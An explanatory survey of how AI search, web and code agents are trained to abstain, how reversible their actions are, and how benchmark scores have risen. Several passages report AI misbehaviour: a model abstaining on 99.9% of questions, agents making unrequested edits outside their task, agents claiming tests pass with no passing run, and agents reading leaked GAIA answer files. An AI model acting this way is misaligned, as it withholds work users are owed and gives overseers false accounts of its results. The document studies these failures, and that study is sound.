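*BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning for correctness. Both versions were given 80 questions and told to answer "I don't know" if they couldn't solve one. Right answers rose from 41% to 51%, but "I don't know" answers fell from 19% to 4%, so wrong answers also rose, from 40% to 45%. The increase in wrong answers is only about four questions, while the drop in "I don't know" answers is about 12.

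Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer, with zero for "I don't know". The expected score of an answer is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p > t$. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and the guess with a 10% chance has an expected score of −8.

### Making wrong answers costly for search agents

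Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried a similar scheme on search agents in *To Answer or to Abstain*. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" a fixed reward $r$. The two schemes are equivalent because subtracting $r$ from all three rewards and dividing by $1-r$ gives Kalai and colleagues' scoring with $t = r$, and GRPO's normalisation cancels both operations.

A model trained without fine-tuning first abstained on 99.9% of questions when the reward for abstaining was just 0.05. In theory, it should have abstained only when its chance of being right was below 5%. The way GRPO calculates advantages may be one reason. If seven runs give wrong answers and one abstains for 0.05, the abstaining run gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone right answer would. On hard questions, a tiny reward therefore reinforces abstaining as strongly as a full reward reinforces a right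 answer.

Fine-tuning the model beforehand prevented the collapse:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% |
| Adjusted to each question | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

In the last row, the reward depends on how often an earlier version of the agent solved the question, and it falls if the model starts abstaining too much. This produced about as many wrong answers as the fixed reward of 0.2, but the share of right answers was 4 points higher. A user who especially needs to avoid errors might still prefer the fixed reward of 0.6, which cut wrong answers by two-thirds and right ones by about a fifth.

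Liu and colleagues reward "I don't know" only if all eight runs on a question fail, and they mostly withhold this reward until accuracy stops improving. Compared with training for correctness alone, this lowered average accuracy on four tests from 51.7% to 50.5% but raised the share of attempted answers that were right from 51.7% to 57.8%. The model trained only for correctness failed about 77% of the questions the agent declined but got the rest right, so some of the agent's caution was unnecessary. Both studies used small models and Wikipedia searches, and Liu and colleagues allowed at most three searches per question, so the results may not apply to runs with hundreds of steps.

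Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that GRPO can also distort the penalty itself. Once a model abstains almost all the time, a group of eight runs rarely contains more than one answer. If that answer is wrong, its advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9, so a confidence threshold of 90% works like one of 50%. In their experiments, penalising errors stopped language models, within ten training steps, from answering questions they could still solve.

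Che and colleagues instead train the model to always answer and report its confidence $c$. The model receives a reward for being right, plus a second reward of $1 - (Y - c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second reward is highest on average when $c$ equals the true chance of being right. After training, software can withhold low-confidence answers. The change improved accuracy and let the models answer more questions, but Che and colleagues did not test it on search agents.

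## How do web agents and code agents differ from search agents?

Search agents only gather information, but web agents and code agents also change things outside their own context, so their mistakes can remain after the run ends. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into the information it has gathered, which the harness can always roll back by cutting the context short, and the changes it has made in the outside world, which the agent can reverse only in some cases.

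### What a web agent sees and does

Most web agents work through a browser, an accessibility tree and a fixed set of actions, according to *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026). The accessibility tree is a structured list of a page's elements, which browsers also provide to screen readers. An entry might describe a button named "Confirm", and the harness adds a label so that the agent can ask to click element 12. Other agents work from screenshots and give the coordinates of each click. This lets them use elements the tree describes badly, such as a chart, but the model has to locate the target precisely. In the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), accuracy on targets less than 16 pixels across ranged from 53.4% for the smallest model to 92.1% for the largest.

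NorthCUA, a family of models that a Shanghai company released in November 2026, uses both screenshots and labelled elements. Its web agent has about two dozen actions, including opening an address, clicking, filling a field, choosing from a menu, scrolling, waiting and switching tabs. It has no separate action for submitting a form, so it clicks a button or presses a key instead. This means it can use the same click action to open a menu or confirm a payment, with only the label of the clicked element differing.

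### Where a booking becomes hard to undo

Suppose a user asks an agent to book an eye test for next week, after 4 pm, at the nearest branch of an optician.

1. The agent opens the optician's site, reads the list of elements and clicks "Book an appointment".
2. It types the user's postcode and selects the nearest branch.
3. It looks for a way to filter by time and finds none, so it scrolls through the calendar and finds a free slot on Wednesday at 4.20 pm.
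4. It clicks the slot, which the site holds for ten minutes.
5. It fills in the user's name, phone number and date of birth.
6. It clicks "Confirm". The optician's system records the booking, charges a deposit and sends an email.
7. It reads the confirmation page and compares the branch, day and time with the request.

Through step 5, the agent can close the tab and the hold will expire. Step 6 is what *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026) calls a commit point, where data goes to the server and usually has lasting effects. The paper's system treats form submissions as irreversible by default. The check in step 7 therefore comes too late to prevent a mistake, and a careful agent would make the same comparison before clicking.

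The user can still cancel, but that may not fully undo the action. *Task-State Governance* (2026) calls such actions compensatable, because a second action can offset the first, and reserves "irreversible" for cases such as deleting an archive or completing a financial settlement. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) say in *Can You Undo It?* that an exact undo requires a full record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it without anyone's help, and no outsider who has already seen or acted on the change. Cancelling an eye test may not meet any of these conditions. The optician may keep the deposit, and another customer may have seen that the slot was taken and gone elsewhere.

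Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of a sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, however, and the figure counts calls rather than tasks. A booking may take 20 calls, of which only one is irreversible.

### Browser, programming interface or terminal

Many sites also have a programming interface, or API, that lets software send a structured request and receive structured data instead of a page. Booking the eye test through an API might take a single request containing the branch, the time and the customer's details. The agent can use predefined tools that each perform one operation, or write its own requests in a terminal, a window for typed commands.

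Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, compared these two approaches with a browser on 729 tasks. The tasks came from three business platforms: ServiceNow, which handles IT support and is the researchers' employer, GitLab, which hosts software projects, and ERPNext, which keeps company records. This table gives the success rate and the average cost per task:

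| Model | Predefined tools | Browser | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

For three of the four models, the browser and terminal were about equally accurate on average, but the terminal cost less than half as much because the agent didn't have to process long page descriptions and screenshots. With every model, however, the terminal did better on ServiceNow and the browser did better on GitLab.

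The predefined tools did badly mainly because they didn't cover enough operations. One agent that had to order an iPad found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing orders, so it filed a support ticket instead. When the researchers gave the agent a single general tool that could send any request, the gap nearly disappeared.

Browser and terminal agents also failed on different tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ServiceNow, the terminal agent solved 55 tasks that the browser agent couldn't, and the browser agent solved 51 that the terminal agent couldn't. For example, the browser agent needed only two clicks to use impersonation, a feature that lets an administrator act as another user. The terminal agent sent what looked like the right request and received a success code, but nothing changed because the feature depends on cookies stored in the browser.

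An agent that always picked the better interface, browser or terminal, would have solved 89.1% of the ServiceNow tasks, but giving agents both helped only the stronger model. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 83.0%, up from 79.1% with the terminal alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the browser for 82% of its calls and did not improve. Most of the tasks needed only a few requests on one platform, so the results may not apply to longer tasks.

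*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) also found that structured access worked better on shopping tasks. Agents that browsed ordinary pages scored 9 points lower on average than agents with other interfaces, on a measure that rewards finding the right products and leaving out the wrong ones. Agents using two of the three other interfaces also used only between a fifth and a half as many tokens on search tasks. But such methods depend on stable, documented APIs, as Hajimiri and colleagues point out, and a small business such as an optician may offer only a web page.

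Browser control is slow because each small action requires the model to look at the page again. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) reports one run in which an agent compared prices and went through a checkout in 43 actions. The run took 205 seconds, or almost 5 seconds per action, and cost about 15 cents.

Speeding up one part of an agent doesn't always make it finish tasks sooner. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents that operate a desktop from screenshots, where 2 to 3 seconds normally pass between an action and the next screenshot. When the researchers cut this delay to under 30 milliseconds, screenshots sometimes arrived before a window had opened, and the agent used the time saved to wait and look again. Less reasoning could also slow an agent down. Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 492 seconds per task at its low reasoning setting and 268 at medium, because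 at the low setting it kept repeating actions that had already failed.

### One site or several

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* shows how much harder tasks are when they involve more than one site. The developers tested their largest model, NorthCUA-Pro, on WebArena-Verified, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of websites. The model could take up to 100 steps per task, and software checked the outcome.

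| Where the task takes place | Completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 89 of 106 | 84.0% |
| Store administration | 151 of 182 | 83.0% |
| GitLab | 131 of 180 | 72.8% |
| Shop | 135 of 187 | 72.2% |
| Map | 77 of 109 | 70.6% |
| All single-site tasks | 583 of 764 | 76.3% |
| Cross-site tasks | 17 of 48 | 35.4% |

The developers conclude that coordinating between sites is still hard even for a model that handles each kind of site well, because the agent has to carry information and requirements from one site to the next. With only 48 cross-site tasks, the true success rate could plausibly be 14 points higher or lower, but even the top of that range is far below 76.3%. In February, *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) reported the same success rate on multi-site tasks, 35.4%, for an earlier browser agent.

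Cross-site tasks are also longer, which could explain the gap by itself. The developers' figures for a smaller model, NorthCUA-Mini, allow a rough test. It completed 70.7% of single-site tasks, with a median of 9 decisions in successful runs, and 25.0% of cross-site tasks, with a median of 17. If every decision carried the same risk on both kinds of task, the expected success rate across sites would be

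$$0.707^{17/9} \approx 52\%.$$

The actual rate was less than half that, so length probably accounts for only part of the gap. The estimate favors the developers' explanation, though, because tasks the model failed may have needed more steps than those it completed.

NorthCUA-Pro did almost as well at changing sites as at reading them. It completed 73.3% of the tasks that required a lasting change and 75.4% of those that asked for information.

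The feedback a web agent receives can reveal some mistakes but not others. In one run, an agent had to find a shop's best-selling brand in the first quarter of 2022. It tried to select "Quarter" as the reporting period, and the action timed out. It then opened the menu, found only day, month and year, chose "Month", and entered 1 January and 31 March as the limits. The resulting report gave it the right answer. The timeout revealed that the first action was impossible, but if the agent had entered a wrong date, the report would have looked just as normal.

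### How a code agent corrects itself

Code agents usually get more informative feedback. To fix the shop checkout that adds the delivery charge twice, the agent finds and reads the code that calculates the total. It then writes a test, a small program that orders one item and checks that delivery is charged only once, and runs it to confirm that it fails. After the agent edits the code, the new test passes, but an older test for orders with free delivery now fails. The agent reads the error message, corrects its edit and reruns all the tests until they pass.

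*ExecCritic* (2026) describes a stricter version of this cycle. The test stays the same, and the agent can revise its first repair up to five times. Before each run, the harness restores the original code and applies only the latest repair, so leftover changes from earlier attempts can't affect the result.

A code agent can run tests repeatedly with little effort, and the tests check what the software does without relying on the agent's own judgment. A search agent can look for a second source, but no website returns an error if it identifies the wrong painter. A web agent gets only some errors flagged. The optician's form rejects a missing phone number, for example, but accepts a booking for the wrong Wednesday. For code agents, the choice of tests also matters. In *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025), selecting a small, relevant set of a project's existing tests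 raised the share of problems that two code agents fixed by 8.0% to 9.4%.

Tests can still give the wrong result. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes false positives, where a wrong solution passes, from false negatives, where a right one fails. If developers use test results as rewards in training, false positives reinforce bad repairs and false negatives penalise good ones.

The risk is greater when the agent writes its own tests. These tests can reveal unusual cases, but *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) warns that wrong expectations can misdirect the repair. If the agent wrongly assumes that delivery is free above £50, it may write a test for that rule and then break the checkout to pass it. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small code agent, includes checks for tests that can't fail whatever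 the code does, and for final messages in which the agent claims the tests pass when the record contains no passing run.

Tests may also miss the purpose of a change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' repairs meant to make software faster. Only 11% included a speed test. When the researchers re-ran 30 repairs that projects had accepted, 18 delivered the promised improvement, while 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. Nearly half changed the software's behaviour on inputs their tests did not cover.

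Code is easier to restore than a booking, because programmers normally keep earlier versions. But Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring the copy saved before an agent's edit also erased any changes a colleague had made to the file since. Merging the versions could remove the agent's edit and keep the colleague's when the two were in separate paragraphs, but it left overlapping edits unresolved. Restoring old code also doesn't reverse a wrong charge that a faulty checkout has already made to a customer's card.

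### Agents that wait

Some tasks require an agent to wait a long time before acting, such as watching an optician's calendar and booking an earlier slot if someone cancels. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, including email, a calendar and a share-trading site. Each site plays back scripted events over ten minutes, and the event the agent is waiting for comes at a random time.

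In 38 tasks, the agent only has to watch and report, for example by reporting when a share price reaches $500. In another 42, it must also act, for example by opening messages to look for an attachment or by applying for a job. In the remaining 20, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still waiting at the end. These 20 tasks penalise agents that report an event because time is running out, but an agent that never reported anything would pass all of them and score 20%.

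The researchers compared two ways of waiting. A sleep tool pauses the agent for a length of time that it chooses. A wait-for tool takes a condition in words, such as "a new email to arrive", checks the page's text every second, and asks the model about new changes only. With GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three models tested, the results were:

| Measure | Wait-for, 10 minutes | Sleep, 10 minutes | Wait-for, 40 minutes | Sleep, 40 minutes |
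|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 75% | 68% | 69% | 56% |
| Median cost per task | $0.23 | $1.17 | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Median reaction time | 51.7 s | 42.3 s | 54.8 s | 38.9 s |

Agents with the sleep tool often paused for only 5 to 10 seconds, or not at all, and each check added to the cost. In the 40-minute version, they failed mostly because they gave up too early. The wait-for tool reacted somewhat more slowly, which would matter when buying concert tickets but probably not when booking an eye test.

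In the ten-minute version, the wait-for tool raised success on watch-and-report tasks from 76% to 92%, but success on tasks that required action fell from 60% to 50%. This is probably because the tool monitors only the open page, and many of those tasks require the agent to look inside messages or events.

Maldaner and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of events is artificial and the sites are simplified. The scoring is also lenient in that an agent that reports an event by mistake still passes a watch-and-report task if the event has already happened.

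### The three kinds compared

| | Search agent | Web agent | Code agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback during the run | New evidence, but no signal that an answer is wrong | Page changes and form errors, but a valid wrong entry goes through | Error messages and test results after each edit |
| Reversibility | Reading leaves nothing to undo | Easy before submission, then dependent on the site and on other people | Easy in a separate copy, harder once others build on the code or use it |
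| Checking the result | Quick for a short answer with a good source | Requires a look at the site's records, including for side effects | Largely automatic, but only for behaviour that the tests cover |

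## How fast have these agents improved?

Agents have improved very quickly on the tests that developers use to compare them. In April 2025, the best search agent missed about half the questions on BrowseComp. By September 2026, the best one missed fewer than one in ten. Scores on some newer tests of computer use and office work have risen as steeply within a few months. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the models, because developers also keep changing the tests, the harnesses and the amount of computation.

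### Facts that are hard to find

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions on subjects such as history, politics, science and entertainment. Human trainers wrote them to have short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the test's makers also confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's deep research couldn't solve them. This selection partly explains why the first scores were low. When OpenAI published the test in April 2025, its GPT-4o model with a browsing tool answered 1.9% of the questions correctly, and deep research answered 51.5%.

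The later scores below come from a leaderboard kept by Steel.dev, a company that provides browsers for agents. Most are the developers' own figures, and all are for a single agent.

| Model | Month | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with browsing | April 2025 | 1.9% |
| OpenAI deep research | April 2025 | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 85.9% |
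| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 90.1% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 91.5% |

The top score on BrowseComp rose by 26 points in the eight months to December 2025, by 12 in the next four months, and by 1.4 in the five after that. In November 2025, the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) still called results on web search tests "sobering" and put success on end-to-end tasks near zero. That description was already out of date for BrowseComp, where deep research had answered half the questions seven months earlier.

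The last three models in the table are too close to rank. With 1,266 questions, the standard error of a score of 91.5% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.915 \times 0.085}{1266}} \approx 0.008,$$

or 0.8 percentage points, which is more than the 0.7 points between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weights model, it scored higher than any closed model running as a single agent on the leaderboard. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but much smaller open models have also caught up with earlier leaders. AREX-2, a 27-billion-parameter system from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, scored 84.0% in September 2026, close to the 84.4% that GPT-5.5 scored in April. AREX-2 could take up to 1,500 turns on a question.

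The best models now score so close to the maximum on BrowseComp that it is no longer much use for comparing them. Anthropic left it out of the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and in November used a test called WANDR to compare its models on search.

### Long lists with evidence

Perplexity's WANDR ("Wide ANd Deep Research") has 500 tasks that require agents to collect large numbers of facts, with evidence for each one. In one task, the agent must find at least 70 American companies that announced a new chief executive or finance chief in March or April 2026. For each company, it must supply one page that proves the appointment and another that proves the stock market listing, for a total of at least 140 records. The median task requires 245 records, according to a report republished by gmagazine.

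A record consists of an item, a web address, excerpts from the page and an answer. The grader opens the page again and checks that the excerpts appear there and support every part of the claim. It then calculates precision $P$, the quality of what the agent submitted, and recall $R$, the quality of the list measured against the full length requested. The score combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

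Suppose an agent must find ten companies and four executives for each. It submits eight companies, four with all the executives right and four with only half right. The soft score gives partial credit, so the eight count as six, for a precision of 6/8, a recall of 6/10 and an $F_1$ of 0.67. The hard score counts only the four fully correct companies, which lowers the $F_1$ to 0.44.

When Perplexity ran six commercial systems on the test, its own scored highest, with a soft score of 0.363 and a hard score of 0.133. Anthropic's system came second, with 0.249 and 0.072. Failures rarely came from being unable to find a usable page. In the results for Perplexity's system, 41.4% of pages missed a substantive requirement and 57.5% of excerpts didn't support the full claim. The system's soft score was 0.531 when the grader checked only retrieval.

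Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports much higher scores: 68.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), 72.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 (also September) and 82.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 (November). The page calls these figures a "relaxed score" but doesn't define the term. The name suggests more lenient grading than Perplexity's, so 0.249 and 82.1% shouldn't be compared directly. The three Claude scores are on the same scale, and the 13.4-point gain from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is much larger than any gain still possible on BrowseComp.

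### Operating a desktop

OSWorld tests whether an agent can use ordinary desktop programs. The newsletter Agent Community (2026) reports that scores rose from 12% to 85% overall. The upper figure matches the 85.0% that Claude Fable 5 scored in June 2026 on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test, so the comparison probably mixes the two versions. Scores on the corrected version had levelled off by then. In a table from R&D World, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April, scored slightly higher than Fable 5, at 85.4%.

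The next version, OSWorld 2.0, is much harder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes it as 108 long tasks on a live Linux computer, which the agent operates through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, with up to 500 actions per task. A task takes a person about 1.6 hours, according to Agent Community. Each task has weighted checkpoints. The partial score gives credit for every checkpoint the agent reaches, while the strict score counts only tasks in which it reaches all of them. An agent that prepares an invoice correctly but misses the last checkpoint, worth 20% of the task, gets 0.8 on the partial score and 0 on the strict one.

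Companies usually advertise the partial score. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% on that measure in September 2026 but completed only 41.7% of the tasks in full. Agent Community had earlier reported that the best system fully completed 20.6%. The increase suggests rapid progress, but the task files have changed since the first release, and Anthropic warns against comparing scores across releases.

These differences can be large. For example, OpenAI's scores for version 2.0 and Anthropic's for version 2.1 cover only the tasks that work without an internet connection.

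| Model | Month | 2.0, OpenAI's figures | 2.0, Anthropic's figures | 2.1, Anthropic's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | | 72.9% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 65.7% | | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 70.2% | 75.4% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 72.6% | | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | | 77.9% | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | | | 87.2% |
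| Gemini 4 Carbon | by November 2026 | | | 81.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | | | 89.3% |

Claude Opus 5 has two scores on version 2.0, five points apart. GPT-6 Astra scores almost seven points higher on version 2.1 than on 2.0, and Fable 5.1 scores nearly six points higher, though neither model changed. Comparing Fable 5.1's 77.9% with Fable 5.2's 89.3% across versions gives a gain of 11.4 points in two months, but the gain is only 5.8 points when both models are scored on the same version.

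The agents have also become faster. In OpenAI's simulations of running time, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier, and scored 6.9 points higher. A person takes 1.6 hours, more than twice as long as GPT-6 Astra, but presumably finishes the task.

### Code, office work and freelance projects

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, tests whether an agent can write a change that a software project would accept. Version 1.1 has 150 tasks based on real changes to open-source projects, many written by the projects' maintainers. The agent receives the code and a description of one problem, then works without help. Hidden tests check that the change works, and further criteria cover its quality. Editing a file outside the task counts as a failure, even if the edit is correct. Cognition released version 2.0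 in October 2026.

FrontierSWE v2 has 34 much longer engineering and research tasks, such as translating a scientific program from one programming language to another. The strongest models often spend close to 20 hours on a single task. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, places an agent in a simulated company with 47 applications. The agent gets a single instruction and has to find the right programming interfaces, make dozens of dependent requests and follow the company's policies. It passes only if every required change to the records is correct. The AutomationBench leaderboard uses a private set of tasks.

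The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. Human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the agent's work in place of a professional's. When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

Anthropic compared five recent models on these tests in November 2026:

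| Test | Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | GPT-6 Astra (September) | Gemini 4 Carbon (by November) | Claude Fable 5.2 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 32.4% | 45.5% | 42.8% | 41.1% | 49.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 56.3% | 62.3% | 65.5% | 61.2% | 69.9% |
| AutomationBench | 31.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 21.3% | 20.8% | | 41.3% |

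The comparison leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer version of OpenAI's model, so it doesn't show which company leads. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is ahead on AutomationBench but behind Fable 5.2 on the other two tests it has scores for.

The most striking jump is on the Remote Labor Index, where the score rose from 17.9% to 41.3% in the two months between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. No other model in the table scores much above 21%. The best AutomationBench score has roughly tripled in about five months, from the 17.1% that Claude Fable 5 scored in June 2026. Part of that rise may reflect safeguards rather than skill, because Fable 5 received a zero on any task where its safety filters intervened.

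Scores on FrontierCode have not risen steadily. On the main set of version 1.1, Claude Fable 5 scored 53.5% in June and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 50.9% in September. Anthropic attributes the drop to small unrequested changes, such as a comment added to a neighbouring file. At higher effort settings, Fable 5.1's rate of correct repairs rose, but it also made more of these changes, and its overall score peaked at the medium setting. On version 2.0, Anthropic ran both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 at a high setting. If version 2.0 also penalises unrequested changes, some of Fable 5.2's 16.7-point gain may come from making fewer of them.

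Scores on Toolathlon, a test of 108 office, shopping, data and research tasks that agents carry out with more than 600 tools, hardly changed between May and September 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.9% (May), Claude Mythos 5 79.3% (June), Claude Opus 5 80.6% (July) and Claude Fable 5.1 77.8% (September). Safety filters ended four of Fable 5.1's 324 attempts, which lowered its score by at most 1.2 points. Anthropic found a few faulty checks in the test, but they affected all the models equally, and scores near 80% still left room to improve.

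OpenAI has also measured agents on its own research. Its November 2026 figures include the 46% success rate mentioned earlier for tasks of two to four hours. According to Udinmwen, agents also passed 79% of checks on training runs. These figures show how well agents performed in one company's work, but little about how quickly they improved.

### What the gains came from

To measure progress in the models alone, a tester would have to hold the test, the harness and the computation constant. Anthropic came fairly close when it ran three models on the same release of OSWorld 2.0, each at maximum effort and with the same limit on actions. The share of tasks fully completed rose from 36.1% for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) to 39.6% for Claude Opus 5 (July) and 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 (September). Better models therefore raised the completion rate by 5.6 percentage points in three months, a solid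 gain but smaller than the headline gains.

Newer models also achieve more for the same money. The coding company Cursor tests agents on tasks typical of its customers' work. Fable 5.1 scored 73.4% on these tasks, compared with 70.5% for Fable 5, and cost little more than half as much per task. Both models have the same price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so more computation can't explain the higher score at a lower cost. The saving probably came largely from using fewer tokens.

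The harness can matter more than a new model. On Steel.dev's leaderboard, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B (February 2026) scores 78.6% on BrowseComp with a harness that discards old context and 69.0% with simple folding. In the comparison of memory methods described earlier, the same model scored at most 54.0%, and folding did better than discarding. The two groups' setups evidently differed in more than memory management. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, a better search engine raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1%. Compacting the context made little difference for Kimi K3, which scored 91.2% with compaction and 90.4% with its full window of a million tokens.

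GPT-6 Astra's 2.4-point lead over Fable 5.1 on the main set of FrontierCode 1.1 (53.3% to 50.9%) may be partly due to a short instruction. OpenAI told Astra to avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary test files. Anthropic found that a similar instruction reduced Fable 5.1's out-of-scope edits, but published scores from runs without it.

Extra computation can substitute for a better model, at least on search. With four agents working in parallel, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.2% on BrowseComp in July 2026, compared with 90.4% for a single agent. The four-agent score was slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra's single-agent score two months later. On WANDR, more effort raised the soft score of Perplexity's system from 0.363 to 0.447. The settings Perplexity tried ranged in cost from 3 cents to almost $325 per task.

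Published scores usually come from a model's more expensive settings. Most of Anthropic's November figures are for each model's highest available effort. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that at this setting the model took about 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on the company's index of mixed tests, more than any of the other 72 models compared on cost. The cost was this high even though the price per token had fallen by a fifth since Fable 5.1. The model wrote 275 million tokens across the index, nearly four times the median. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers now spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Someone who runs the same model at a cheaper setting may get much of the improvement, but probably won't match the published score.

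## Do high scores carry over to live websites and finished work?

High scores carry over only in part. By late 2026, the best agents scored above 90% on several older tests of web use, but they fully completed only about half the tasks on newer tests built from everyday requests. Published results are lower still for making bookings and purchases, and for producing documents that someone could use without changes. Flaws in the older tests inflated agents' scores, while strict grading in the newer tests and websites that block automated visitors can make agents look less capable than they are.

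### Tests with the answers within reach

GAIA has 466 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and images, and reason over several steps. In mid-November 2026, the top GAIA score on Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* was 92.36%.

Such a score means little if the agent can look up the answers. When a team at Princeton University audited the harness it uses to run agents on GAIA, it found that they could. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes three leaks:

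- Each question came in a file that also contained the correct answer. The harness passed on only the question, but the agent could open the folder and read the whole file. The team removed the answers.
- The location of each attachment included the name "GAIA", which revealed that the agent was taking a well-known test. The team removed the name.
- Copies of the questions and answers were available online. In many cases the agent went straight to one, such as a copy of the answer file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The team blocked the common sites that host them.

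The online copies are the hardest leak to close. Many GAIA questions require the web, so the team can't disconnect the agent, and a list of blocked sites covers only the copies the team knows about. The first two leaks were specific to Princeton's harness, but any agent with a browser can reach an online copy unless its developers prevent it. This doesn't prove that the agents at the top of the leaderboard reached one.

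The same audit also found faults that lowered scores. For example, the agent failed every question with an attached Excel file because the harness lacked the software to open it. Two developers' GAIA scores may therefore differ because their harnesses raised or lowered them.

SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test for code agents, has a related flaw. It consists of 500 real problems from Python projects, and software tests check each fix. In February 2026, OpenAI declared that the benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI's reasons were that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

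Software tests that reject correct fixes should hold scores down, but scores kept rising, and Claude Opus 5 later reached 97%. An agent can pass such a test only by matching a detail missing from the problem description, which is much easier for a model trained on the original fix. Some of that 97% may therefore come from memorized fixes rather than skill.

### One agent, two scores on WebVoyager

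WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 popular live websites, including Amazon, Google Flights and Booking.com. A system running on Claude Fable 5 had the top score in mid-November, at 99.19%.

In March 2026, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, reported an audit in which two people checked every task. They found 11 shortcomings, some in the tasks and some in how developers run them:

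- More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates, many of which had passed. Developers replaced them in different ways, and a date further ahead can take more clicks to reach in a calendar.
- One task was to "book" a hotel near the Louvre, though its author apparently wanted the agent only to find one.
- About 15% of the tasks were easy to answer from memory or with a single search, such as the world record for the men's 100 metres.
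- An agent that got stuck on one site could usually switch to another or to a general search engine.
- Developers ran their agents from different countries, where the sites can look different, and handled CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out automated visitors) in different ways.

The researchers rewrote the test with 535 tasks. Each task names the website to use, sets any dates relative to the day of the run and defines success. Human graders of the new version agreed with each other 95.9% of the time. Operator, OpenAI's web agent, completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original test. Its success rate ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site.

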